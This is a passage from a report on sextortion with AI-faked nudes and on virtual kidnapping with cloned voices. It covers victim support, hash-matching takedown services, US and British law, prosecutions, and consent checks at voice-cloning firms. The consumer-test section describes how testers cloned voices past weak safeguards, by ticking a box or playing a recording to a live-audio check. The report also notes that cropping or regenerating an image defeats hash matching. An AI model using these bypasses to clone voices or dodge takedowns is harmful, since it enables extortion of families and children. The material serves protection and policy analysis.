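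A fabricated image probably spares the victim some guilt but little of the fear, which comes from the prospect of other people seeing it. People helping a victim should not assume that the danger is lower because the image is fake. Report Remove could test this because its records already separate images that children believe are fake from other images, and identify reports that mention sextortion. With the children's consent, Childline could ask sextortion victims in both groups the same questions about sleep, fear, school attendance and thoughts of self-harm a few weeks after the threat. The answers would cover only children who had sought help, and counsellors would have to be ready to step in if a child was still at risk.

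## Responding to sexual blackmail and removing the images

The response to sexual blackmail is the same whether the image is real or fabricated. The victim should:

1. Tell someone they trust. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988.
2. Stop replying, and send no money or further pictures.
3. Save the threats, account names, phone numbers, links and payment details, and then block the sender.
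4. Report the account to the platform and the threat to the police.
5. Start removal, even if the extortioner hasn't published anything yet.

Victims need support first because they may be at risk of self-harm. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025). The survey found that one in seven victims had harmed themselves because of the experience, including 28% of LGBTQ+ victims.

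Victims should save evidence before blocking the extortioner, because they may not be able to open the extortioner's profile afterwards. They should also keep their own accounts, since deleting one can destroy messages that investigators need.

In a guide for parents, the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) stress the value of an adult who can respond "calmly, appropriately and confidently". In practice, a parent can ask whether the child is safe before asking how the extortioner got the picture, then take over the phone so the child doesn't have to read the threats. A teenager who, like Heacock, urgently needs to borrow money but won't explain why may also need to be asked whether they are safe.

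A school that receives a demand should give it to the police, put one staff member in charge and tell the families of the pupils in the pictures. This is easier if the school already has a plan. *The Growing Concerns of Generative AI and Child Sexual Exploitation*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), recommends clear rules of conduct, an incident plan and staff training. According to CDT's *Understanding Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII)* (2025), 15% of US students had heard of a deepfake intimate image of someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. Many of them may have heard about the same incident, though, and most such images are probably not used for blackmail.

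### Evidence that a parent or teacher shouldn't copy

An adult can screenshot a fake nude of themselves as evidence. If the picture shows someone under 18, saving or forwarding it may be a crime, even for a parent. British law forbids making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. *Online influences*, guidance for professionals in Britain, warns that viewing them is also illegal.

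American law is less uniform. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real child (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A nudified photograph of a pupil does depict a real child, so parents and teachers can't rely on that ruling.

The safest course is to record the words of the threat, the account name and any link, leave the picture where it is, and let the police decide how to collect it. Staff shouldn't ask a pupil to send them the picture or pass it to colleagues. In the United States, a child or parent can report the blackmail to NCMEC through its CyberTipline or by calling 1-800-843-5678. NCMEC advises reporting it even if the child has already used its removal service.

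### What happens after payment or refusal

The earlier calculation about a $5,400 ransom assumed that payment would free the child. In sexual blackmail, payment buys only a promise. Paying makes sense only if:

(chance of release after refusal − chance of release after payment) × cost of release > total payments

No published study appears to measure both chances in comparable groups of victims. The available figures come from reports and surveys on other questions.

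Thorn analysed reports of financial sextortion. Among those that described some effect on the victim, 38% mentioned a payment, and 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands. But only 8.9% of the reports described any effect, so payments appear in about 3.4% of all the reports. The 27% is probably too low, since victims who report soon after paying can't know whether the extortioner will demand more later. Thorn notes that, in findings from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, threats continued for a large majority of victims who paid.

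Victims mainly fear the release of their images, more than further demands. ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens* states that most threats are not carried out, and that about one in six victims reported that someone had shared their images or information. It doesn't give separate figures for victims who paid and those who refused.

An older survey gives higher figures. Fight the New Drug, an American group that campaigns against pornography, reports that offenders carried out their threats, or tried to, in nearly a third of cases. The figure was 38% when the victim knew the offender in person and 20% when the two had met online. The group states that threats continued for 64% of victims who complied and became more frequent for 68%, but those two percentages can't describe the same group of victims.

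In older research, complying with a blackmailer often meant something other than paying. The 1,631 victims in *Sextortion* mostly faced former partners who wanted to force a reconciliation or humiliate them, or people they had met online who wanted more sexual images. An angry former partner may release a picture out of spite, but a stranger who extorts people for money gains nothing by releasing it once the victim has stopped replying.

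Digital Forensics Corp.'s *How Often do Sextortionists Follow Through?* gives the most precise figure on payment, a 42% chance that a blackmailer carries out the threat even after being paid, but it is also the least reliable source. The figure comes from the company's own 2023 survey. The company sold help to frightened victims, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it, alleging that it had taken at least $60 million for services it didn't provide.

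*FTC* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company charged $1,499 to $20,000 for a first phase of help. The FTC alleges that staff simply blocked the extortioner through the victim's account settings, invented chat transcripts and reused saved map coordinates, often in Nigeria or the Philippines, as the extortioner's location. Staff allegedly told customers that ignoring and blocking the extortioner, which the FBI has long recommended, was "the last thing you want to do". A court has temporarily stopped the company from doing business while the case continues.

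The advice not to pay therefore rests more on incentives than on measured outcomes. A victim who pays shows the extortioner that they have money and are frightened enough to send it. In the Delhi case, the extortioner came back to the woman months later. If an extortioner publishes the picture, he loses his main threat. Some publish anyway, so nobody should promise a victim that refusing will keep the picture private. Someone who has already paid can still refuse to pay more, and should contact the bank or payment company at once.

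### How a fingerprint blocks a picture

Hash matching lets platforms look for a picture without the victim having to send it to them. Two free services offer it worldwide. NCMEC's *Take It Down* is for images of people under 18, and StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta, is for images of adults. The age of the person in the picture decides which one to use, so a 30-year-old with a picture from age 16 should use Take It Down. The process is much the same in both:

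1. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. The picture itself stays on the device.
3. The service adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms.
4. The platforms calculate hashes for the pictures on their services and compare them with the list.
5. If a hash matches, the platform can review the picture and remove it.

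Nobody can rebuild the picture from its hash, so victims can use the services before anything has been published. SWGfL recommends this when a picture is at risk of spreading across several platforms. Take It Down is anonymous and can't tell users whether a platform has found a match. StopNCII gives users a case number and PIN to check progress, but *How StopNCII.org Works* warns that StopNCII can't recover either one if lost.

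The hashing method determines how much a file can change and still be matched. For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, which measure what the picture looks like. PDQ reduces a photograph to 256 ones and zeros. A resized copy will differ from the original in only a few of them, while two unrelated pictures will differ in about half, so a platform can treat a small number of differences as a match. For video, StopNCII uses MD5, which gives a completely different result if even one byte of the file changes.

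StopNCII's *FAQ* warns that cropping a picture, adding a filter or clipping a video can prevent a match, and the victim then has to hash the altered version separately. Newly generated fakes are even harder to catch. If an extortioner runs the same holiday photograph through a nudify tool again, the new image will show a different body, and its hash will usually match nothing on the list. Hashing the holiday photograph wouldn't help, because the platform would look for that photograph and not the nude.

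Private messages are a more serious gap. Neither service works on encrypted platforms, where the company can't see the pictures users send. Extortioners commonly threaten to send the picture directly to family and friends, and a picture sent on an encrypted app would reach them even if every public platform had the hash. Hiding the friends list and warning the closest contacts that a fake may arrive could do more against this threat than hash matching, which is most useful once other people repost the same file on participating platforms.

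Take It Down's instructions are hard for a child to follow when the picture is fabricated. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* confirms that the service accepts AI-generated images, but the instructions tell users to submit from the device that took the picture, and the child did not take the fake. They also tell users never to download a picture in order to submit it. If the file is already on the child's phone, the software can hash it there. If the child has only seen it in a chat or on a website, the CyberTipline is the better route. StopNCII, which serves adults, accepts screenshots if the user removes any border without cutting into the picture.

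### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. The criminal part took effect when President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven offences under the Act. They cover authentic images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable person created or altered with AI or other technology. The table shows the maximum prison terms.

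| Offence | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an image of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Publishing an image of a minor | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish an image of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
| Threatening to publish an image of a minor | 3 years | 30 months |

For images of adults, prosecutors must prove that the publication caused harm or that the defendant intended it to. They must also show that what the image depicts isn't a matter of public concern and that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. A forgery is covered if the person didn't consent to its publication, while an authentic image must come from circumstances in which they could reasonably expect privacy. For images of minors, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse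 someone sexually. Images that break specified child-exploitation laws fall under those laws instead.

The threat offences apply when someone intentionally threatens to publish an image in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. An extortioner can therefore break the law without publishing anything. The shorter maximum sentence for threatening to publish fake images is hard to justify on the basis of harm, because victims fear exposure whether the image is real or fake.

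The law also doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might decide that sending a picture to one person in a private message isn't publishing, so threatening to do so might not be an offence under the Act. However, at least one federal court has read the word in another part of the same statute to include Twitter's direct messages. Many sextortion victims receive this kind of threat, although prosecutors can also use laws against extortion and stalking.

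### Getting a picture removed within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an intimate image as soon as possible and within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. These duties apply to public websites and apps that mainly host material from users, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. They don't apply to email or internet access providers.

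The request must be in writing, identify the picture and where to find it, state briefly that the victim believes in good faith that it was published without consent, and include a signature and contact details. A representative can send it for the victim. The victim should note the time, because the deadline runs from when the platform receives the request. If the platform misses the deadline, the victim can complain to the FTC, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

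The FTC tells the public that the removal duty covers deepfakes, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Act supports this reading because it defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. A platform could still dispute it, because the removal rules mention only "intimate visual depictions" while the criminal rules name digital forgeries separately.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) warned that platforms that break the removal rules risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. NCOSE campaigned for the law, and its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* lists Meta, Apple, X, TikTok and Discord among the companies that received letters about their duties. The FTC also told 12 providers of nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by offering no way to request removal. These letters don't show how often platforms meet the deadline.

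Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that in June 2026 the US government announced it had seized two websites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women. It also describes the first conviction, which involved blackmail with generated images. James Strahler, an Ohio man, made AI images of women he knew, including former girlfriends, having sex with relatives. He demanded real nudes and threatened to send the fakes to the women's friends and families if they refused.

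The evidence that he used AI is much stronger than in most of the cases described earlier. Police examined his phone, and prosecutors said he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and used over 100 web-based models. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Most of that term must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, because the Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult.

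Strahler's conviction under the Act was for publishing forgeries, and the two other prosecutions Beck describes also concerned uploads to adult websites. These cases don't show how courts will apply the threat offences to a stranger who never publishes the picture and may be abroad.

### The risk of wrongful removal

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), law professor Jess Miers accepts that sharing intimate images without consent does serious harm but calls the Act a "weapon of mass censorship". Cole reports that other critics fear the strict deadline invites misuse. Someone could request the removal of a lawful picture, and a platform with 48 hours to respond may delete it without much checking.

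The Act gives platforms a reason to remove images even when a request may be invalid. They aren't liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but they can face a penalty for leaving an unlawful one up. Suppose a post is worth $1 to a platform and every failure to remove an unlawful image costs $53,088. Removing the post would be cheaper even if the request had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being valid. The real incentive is weaker, because the FTC can't pursue every failure and the law requires platforms only to "reasonably comply".

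ARI (2025), a US advocacy group that supported the Act, replies that the law is narrowly tailored, serves a compelling interest and restricts images with little or no expressive value. This is a good answer to the claim that the government may not restrict such images at all, but a weaker one to the worry about mistaken requests, which concern pictures the Act was never meant to cover. For instance, the exception for matters of public concern is part of the criminal offences but is not a stated condition of the removal process.

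An independent audit could measure the problem by sampling removal requests and checking how many were for lawful pictures, how many unlawful pictures stayed online, and how long each decision took. If platforms published only their number of removals, one that removed pictures carelessly would look better than one that checked requests carefully.

### The British approach

Britain also makes it illegal to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent or to threaten to do so. Unlike the American Act, its criminal law also covers making a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking someone else to make one, so police can act before anyone makes a threat. This difference matters less once blackmail has begun, because the threat is a crime in both countries.

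At Report Remove, Britain's removal service for children, IWF analysts assess the images, whereas Take It Down leaves any review to the platform that finds a match. The analysts' check makes a lawful picture less likely to end up on a blocking list, but a child who is already ashamed has to let a stranger see the image.

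## Investigating and prosecuting the extortioners

Removing a picture protects one victim, but the extortioner can still threaten others. To stop him, investigators have to identify him and prove that he made the threat. They seldom have to prove that he used AI, because extortion law punishes the threat and the demand, whatever false evidence comes with them.

### Securing people and evidence

An investigator's first task is to find out who is in danger. In a virtual kidnapping, that means locating the supposed hostage and stopping a parent who may still be driving between money-transfer counters. A student persuaded by the criminals to hide may still be taking their orders by phone when the police arrive. Officers should first ask a victim of sexual blackmail about self-harm.

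The supposed hostage's phone can be as useful as the family's. A coerced student's phone may hold the criminals' instructions and the original hostage photographs. If the hostage staged the kidnapping himself, he is a suspect, and officers should secure his phone before he can delete anything.

Officers should copy the family's messages, pictures and recordings in their original form. An original file may include the date it was made and the software used. Calculating a hash of each file on the first day lets a court check later that nobody has changed it.

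Companies hold much of the other evidence, and some of it disappears quickly. The retention periods below are typical but vary between companies and countries.

| Evidence | What it can prove | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, pictures and voicemails | What the extortioner threatened and demanded | Within seconds if the message is timed |
| Phone company records | Which numbers were connected, when and for how long | After months or years |
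| App and social media records | Which phone numbers, email addresses and internet connections an account used | After weeks or months for logins, or sooner if the company deletes the account |
| Payment records | Which account received the money and where it went next | After years, though the money itself can be gone within hours |
| Camera footage from a transfer counter | Who collected the cash | After days or weeks, when the recorder overwrites it |
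| Logs of a voice or image service | Which customer made a clip or picture | Depends on the company, which may keep nothing |
| A suspect's phone or computer | How somebody made the fake and who received it | Whenever the suspect wipes it or throws it away |

In the United States, investigators can order a company to preserve records for 90 days, and renew the order for another 90, while they seek the legal authority to read them. A subpoena is usually enough to get a customer's name and payment details, but the contents of messages generally require a warrant. A preservation order covers only records that still exist, so if a victim waits several months to report the crime, there may be little left to preserve.

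### Tracing the number, the account and the money

Police can trace an extortion call to a phone without establishing who was speaking. In October 2008 a caller who seemed to be crying told a grandmother that he was her grandson Aaron, that people had tied him up and that they wanted £5,000. The caller rang again and asked for Aaron's mother's phone number, which the real Aaron would presumably have known. The Court of Appeal's *Lambert, R. v* (2009) records that police traced the call to Lewis Lambert. According to the prosecution, Aaron owed Lambert money. Lambert denied making the call, so the jury had to decide whose voice it was, and convicted him.

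Caller ID spoofing slows a trace. The investigator has to ask the victim's phone company which company passed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and so on until one can name the customer who placed the call. The search may end at a foreign company that doesn't answer.

Social media records can identify someone who never used an ordinary phone line. Meta gave the FBI information that helped identify suspects in a sextortion scheme in Côte d'Ivoire, according to the Justice Department. American lawyers then compiled the evidence and presented it to the Ivorian authorities, who made the arrests.

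Investigators who trace the payments often find someone closer to the victims. In a case against four men in Wilmington, Delaware, the Justice Department alleged that they and others tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and obtained about $1.9 million through CashApp and Apple Pay alone. Prosecutors also charged a man in Abidjan, whom the Ivorian authorities had arrested separately. A foreign extortioner who wants American payments often needs someone in the United States to receive them, and American police can arrest that person without extradition. But the account holder may know little about the threats, so investigators also need messages that show what that person agreed to do.

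### Matching a clip to a customer

A company that sells voice cloning may keep the recordings a customer uploads, the words the customer types, the finished audio, and the customer's payment details and internet address. An investigator with a saved clip could use those records in four steps:

1. Ask the company for clips that customers made shortly before the call, or during it if the voice answered questions.
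2. Search the stored text for the words the victim heard.
3. Compare the remaining clips with the saved one, and the uploaded recordings with the relative's real voice.
4. Use payment and login records to find out who controlled the account.

Suppose a service made 5 million clips in the week before the call and one in 100,000 contained the same words. That leaves 50 clips, and probably only one of them was made from recordings of the person whose voice was imitated. The files won't match exactly, because a phone line changes the sound.

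Investigators could begin this search without a recording. DeStefano remembered the words "Mom, I messed up" and knew when her phone had rung. A log entry showing that someone had generated those words in a clone of her daughter's voice just before the call would have been far stronger evidence of cloning than her certainty about the voice.

The search is easier for a nudified picture. If the victim can find the ordinary photograph that the extortioner altered, an image service can compare that photograph's hash with the hashes of its customers' uploads.

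Investigators first have to know which of many voice services to ask, and a court may refuse to let them search every customer's words. If the criminal used voice conversion and spoke the words himself, there may be no text to search. An account opened with a stolen card leads to the card's owner rather than the criminal. Investigators do not appear to have identified a caller through a voice service's logs in any public extortion case.

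Anyone can download certain voice and image models and run them without an internet connection. If a criminal does this on his own computer, no company receives the recordings and text he enters or the fake he produces. The website that supplied the model may have logged the download, but thousands of other people may have downloaded it. The useful evidence is then on the criminal's own devices, which police can seize only after they have identified him some other way.

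### Why the threat doesn't have to be true

The main US offence is *Interstate communications*, section 875 of the federal criminal code. Its four parts cover phone calls and messages that cross state or national borders.

| Part | What it covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Demanding a ransom for the release of a kidnapped person | 20 years |
| (b) | Threatening to kidnap or injure someone, with intent to extort | 20 years |
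| (c) | Making the same threats without having to intend extortion | 5 years |
| (d) | Threatening someone's property or reputation, or threatening to accuse them of a crime, with intent to extort | 2 years |

Part (b) fits most virtual kidnappings. Model jury instructions from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, require prosecutors to prove two things:

1. The defendant knowingly sent a message across state or national borders that contained a "true threat" to kidnap or injure someone.
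2. The defendant did so intending to extort money or something else of value.

A "true threat" is a serious one, not a joke or an exaggeration. Under the instructions, prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant meant to carry out the threat or obtained any money. The Justice Department's *1072. Special Considerations in Proving a Threat* reports that most courts agree about intent, but it cites an appeals court that ruled the other way in 1971. A caller in another country who threatens to shoot a child can therefore commit the offence even if the child is safe at school.

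Part (a) fits less well because it refers to the release of a "kidnapped person", and a defendant could argue that nobody was kidnapped. A charge under part (b) isn't open to that argument.

Part (d) covers sextortion, because a fake nude can damage a person's reputation just as a real one can. It could also cover someone who poses as a police officer and threatens to accuse a student of a crime. If the extortioner demands nude pictures instead of money, prosecutors have to show that the pictures are a "thing of value". The maximum sentence is two years, a tenth of the maximum for threatening injury, which gives prosecutors a reason to add charges such as cyberstalking, fraud and, where the victim is a child, sexual exploitation.

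### Blackmail in England and Wales

Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* makes blackmail punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a demand with menaces, that the demand was unwarranted, and that he wanted to gain something or cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the defendant believes both that he has reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to enforce it. A demand can be blackmail under the Act even if someone else would carry out the threat.

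Lambert's lawyer tested that last point by arguing that Lambert had posed as the victim, so he hadn't threatened to do anything and had no power to carry out the threat. The Court of Appeal said it made "absolutely no difference" which part the caller played. The grandmother faced the same pressure to pay for her grandson's safety. The judges added that an innocent person who merely reports a threat, as a real hostage might, isn't guilty of blackmail. It is less clear whether a coerced student would be guilty, because the student knows the kidnapping is staged but may be acting out of fear.

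English courts can also try someone who sends the demand from abroad. In *Pogmore, R. v* (2017), a balloon pilot was accused of emailing threats from Nepal to the directors of an English company. The trial judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction because the pilot had made his demands outside the country. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a new trial because the directors had received the emails in England. Police still have to bring the defendant before the court.

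### What AI-specific offences add

AI-specific offences are most useful when nobody has made a demand. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, lets prosecutors charge someone who publishes a fake nude without demanding anything. It also makes the picture's origin part of the case, though prosecutors don't have to prove that AI was used, since ordinary photo editing would also count.

The Act doesn't cover a cloned voice or a fake photograph of a clothed hostage. This does little harm to prosecutions, because threatening to injure the hostage already carries up to 20 years in prison. Proof that the suspect used AI can still help prosecutors in an ordinary extortion case. If his laptop contains a clone of the daughter's voice and a draft of the ransom message, he will find it hard to claim that somebody else made the call.

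### The Houston prosecution

The best-documented American virtual kidnapping prosecution, that of Yanette Rodriguez Acosta, did not involve AI. A grand jury indicted her on ten counts in July 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Woman Charged in Virtual Kidnapping Scheme* (2017). Eight were for wire fraud, one for conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one for conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to Courthouse News.

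None of the ten charges against Acosta was for extortion. Wire fraud means using phone lines or the internet to obtain money by deception, so the lie about a kidnapping was part of the crime. In a hoax, the lie supports a fraud charge and the threat supports an extortion charge, and prosecutors can choose whichever is easier to prove against a particular defendant. Acosta was accused of helping a caller in a Mexican prison, and financial charges suit an accomplice who handles the money.

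According to the indictment, the caller, Ismael Ramirez, demanded ransoms from 39 people between 20 August and 21 October 2015. One woman told the court that she had heard what she thought was her 13-year-old son screaming and believed the caller had cut off his fingers. She still had panic attacks three years later.

Acosta pleaded guilty to the two conspiracy counts in February 2018. That September, a judge sentenced her to 88 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, the judge spoke of her "gleeful disregard for the victims".

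### Arrests and extraditions in West Africa

Most recent cross-border cases concern sextortion from Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. In December 2026 the US government linked 13 men in the two countries to cases in which American children had died, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026). The charges against them don't depend on whether the images were real, so the cases are weak evidence of how often extortioners use AI.

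Nigeria extradites suspects, but slowly. Police there arrested Afeez Adewale in August 2023 over a scheme linked to a young man's death in Pennsylvania, and he reached the United States in February 2026, the Justice Department (2026) said. Police also arrested Adebola Adekunle in August 2023, but Nigeria did not extradite him until 27 August 2026, John (2026) reported in *Nigerian Extradited to U.S. for Fatal Sextortion of Minor*. Adekunle is accused in the case of Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old from Mississippi who died by suicide in December 2022, and could face life in prison.

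Côte d'Ivoire doesn't extradite its citizens, but its own courts have imposed long sentences. allAfrica's *U.S. Clamps Down On Nigerian, Ivorian Sextortion Rings Over Teen Deaths* (2026) lists terms of 10 to 20 years for sextortion and money laundering, and eight more defendants are awaiting trial there.

| Defendants | Charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel and Samson Ogoshi (Michigan) | Conspiracy to sexually exploit minors | 17.5 years each |
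| Imoleayo Aina (Pennsylvania) | Cyberstalking, threat to injure reputation, receiving proceeds of extortion, money laundering conspiracy, wire fraud | 6 years |
| Samuel Abiodun (Pennsylvania) | Money laundering conspiracy, wire fraud | 5 years |
| Afeez Adewale (Pennsylvania) | Money laundering conspiracy, wire fraud | 5 years |
| Alfred Kassi, Moussa Diaby and Oumar Cisse (Côte d'Ivoire) | Sextortion and money laundering schemes | 20 years each |
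| Rodrigue Koffi, Bali Daboue and Diawara Mohamed Douba (Côte d'Ivoire) | Sextortion and money laundering schemes | 10 years each |

The Ogoshi brothers' scheme led to the death of 17-year-old Jordan DeMay and targeted more than 100 other people, according to the Justice Department. Their sentences were about three times as long as those in Pennsylvania, probably in part because prosecutors could use child exploitation law. Prosecutors called Aina the "driving force" of the Pennsylvania scheme, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Man Jailed Six Months in U.S. Over Online Extortion Scheme*, whose headline wrongly gives his six-year sentence as six months. The court also ordered him to pay $3,250 in restitution, according to allAfrica's *Us Court Jails Nigerian for Extortion That Led to Young Man's Death* (2025). Ogunsemore (2026) reported in *Third Nigerian jailed five years in US over sextortion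 case* that Adewale was sentenced later, in July 2026.

### A conviction with proof of AI

The clearest conviction for threats backed by AI-generated images is that of James Strahler, an Ohio man sentenced to 15 years in September 2026. He had pleaded guilty that April to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. His phone held AI tools and 2,400 images and videos that investigators flagged as showing nudity, altered abuse material or violence.

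Investigators found him without needing AI evidence. One of his victims confided in him as a friend, and he offered sympathy while secretly sending her the messages. According to Beck, police questioned him two days after she reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. Three months later the messages resumed, this time to her co-worker, and she began to get calls that displayed her bosses' numbers. Investigators then examined his phone and found that he had targeted two more women.

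Strahler had dated his victims, lived in the same state as the police who questioned him, and demanded nude pictures instead of money. A stranger abroad would be much harder to catch. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts said that cases involving AI-generated images are becoming harder to prosecute. There appears to be no published conviction in which prosecutors proved that a virtual kidnapper had cloned the supposed hostage's voice.

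### How many offenders are reached

TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal court data, counted 302 prosecutions and 170 convictions under section 875 from October 2025 to March 2026. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, or about 44,600 every six months. That is one prosecution for roughly every 148 complaints.

The ratio is only a rough guide. Section 875 also covers threats unrelated to extortion, which inflates the number of prosecutions. But prosecutors charge many extortioners under other laws, as they did Acosta, and one case can account for a hundred victims, as the Ogoshis' did. The ratio also leaves out foreign prosecutions and victims who never complain.

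Large operations lead to few arrests compared with the number of accounts they remove. Starks (2026), in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*, reported 28 arrests and the removal of more than 3.7 million accounts, or about 130,000 accounts per arrest. One criminal can run many accounts, but losing them disrupts him less than prison would because he can replace them more easily. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had pursued more than 800 defendants since March, but that total covers scams of every kind.

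Prison doesn't always stop an extortioner either, since Ramirez was already in prison when he phoned the families in the Houston case. Extraditions that take three years also deter others less, because they can watch a friend earn money for a long time before anything happens to him.

### Whether complaints fell after large arrests

No published study appears to have measured whether arrests reduced sextortion or virtual kidnapping. The FBI's annual totals of extortion complaints don't show a fall. Nigerian police arrested Adewale and Adekunle in August 2023 as part of a wider operation with the FBI, and complaints rose by 79% from 2023 to 2024. Complaints might have risen faster without the arrests, and the totals include extortion from every country. The Ivorian sentences and the West African operation of 2026 are too recent to appear in annual figures.

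Researchers could get a better answer by comparing complaints linked to the country where the arrests took place with complaints linked to other countries:

effect of arrests = change in complaints linked to that country − change in complaints linked to other countries

Suppose complaints linked to Nigeria fell from 1,000 to 900 a month after a wave of arrests, while those linked to other countries rose from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect would be −100 − 200, or 300 fewer complaints a month. But if some gangs had moved from Nigeria to a neighbouring country, this estimate would overstate how many complaints the arrests prevented. Investigators could check for such moves by looking for the same payment accounts, scripts and pictures in complaints from before and after the arrests.

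## Controls on AI tools and labels of origin

Police catch few extortionists, and usually only after they have threatened many people. Controls on AI tools could work earlier by making voice clones and fake nudes harder to produce. Labels of origin could help people recognise these fakes once they are made.

### Consent checks on voice-cloning services

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The testers used existing recordings of a colleague, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them clone the voice after they ticked a box to say they had the legal right to do so, or made a similar statement. None of the four had a technical way to check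 whether the speaker had agreed, so a user willing to lie could clone a voice without consent.

The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, did more. Resemble AI required live audio instead of an uploaded file, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. The check therefore didn't establish that a person was speaking live. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which NBC Miami called "somewhat effective".

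A thorough spoken-consent check has four steps:

1. The service shows a sentence that nobody could have predicted.
2. The person whose voice is to be cloned reads it aloud.
3. Software confirms that the words are right and that the voice matches the other recordings.
4. Software checks that the reading is not itself synthetic.

The unpredictable sentence stops scammers from using old recordings, such as a daughter's holiday videos, because they won't contain it. But a clone made with a less careful service can read any sentence. As long as competitors have no consent check, one company's check therefore depends on the fourth step, audio detection, and detectors often miss clones from generators they weren't trained on.

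Strict checks can also exclude legitimate users. Someone who has lost their voice to illness and wants to rebuild it from old recordings can't read a sentence aloud, so a service would need another way to confirm who they are.

Companies could also find out more about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address, according to Claburn, who covered the test for The Register. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI $1, while the others were free. Even a $1 payment can leave a record for investigators. Consumer Reports argued that products with so few safeguards might already break consumer protection law.

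### Senator Hassan's questions

In April 2026 US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). ElevenLabs, LOVO and Speechify had required users only to tick a box in the Consumer Reports test, which did not include VEED.

The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters. The one to ElevenLabs has ten main questions, several of them about the weak points of consent checks. Hassan asked whether customers must record audio live, whether they must read a unique script, and how the company verifies that the recording is authentic. She also asked how many people the company had banned for scams, how it stopped them from returning, and whether the public or the police could detect a mark in its audio.

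ElevenLabs has a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone, but it covers public figures, while extortioners imitate members of ordinary families, such as Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. The company's rules also forbid cloning a child's voice. To enforce that rule, the company has to recognise a child from a recording, which is hard with teenagers because their voices can sound adult.

Hassan also asked whether ElevenLabs blocks phrases that are common in scams. A filter might catch a script in which a supposed bank employee asks for a password. It would have much more trouble with "Mom, I messed up", the words Jennifer DeStefano remembered, because screenwriters and game designers could have innocent reasons to generate them.

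The companies do not appear to have published their answers. They may have tightened their checks since March 2025, but Hassan's letter, written 13 months later, still relied on the Consumer Reports test and a 2024 review of eight services by the news outlet Proof. Repeating the Consumer Reports test would be cheap and would show what has changed.

Her letter also mentions a New York man sentenced to prison for stealing around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families in a distress scam. The conviction proves the theft, but the letter's only evidence of voice cloning is the victims' own belief, which ranks lowest on the scale used for the kidnapping cases.

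A bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress would create a federal right to control AI copies of one's voice and likeness, according to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the NO FAKES Act to Regulate AI Replicas*. The campaign group Public Citizen says Tennessee already has a law against cloning someone's voice for profit. Rights like these help most when the victim can identify whoever made the copy, but a family called from an untraceable number usually can't.

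### Nudify tools in the app stores

Apple and Google forbid apps that digitally undress people, but the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (January 2026) found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. There were 64 different apps in total, as 38 were in both stores. The group tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

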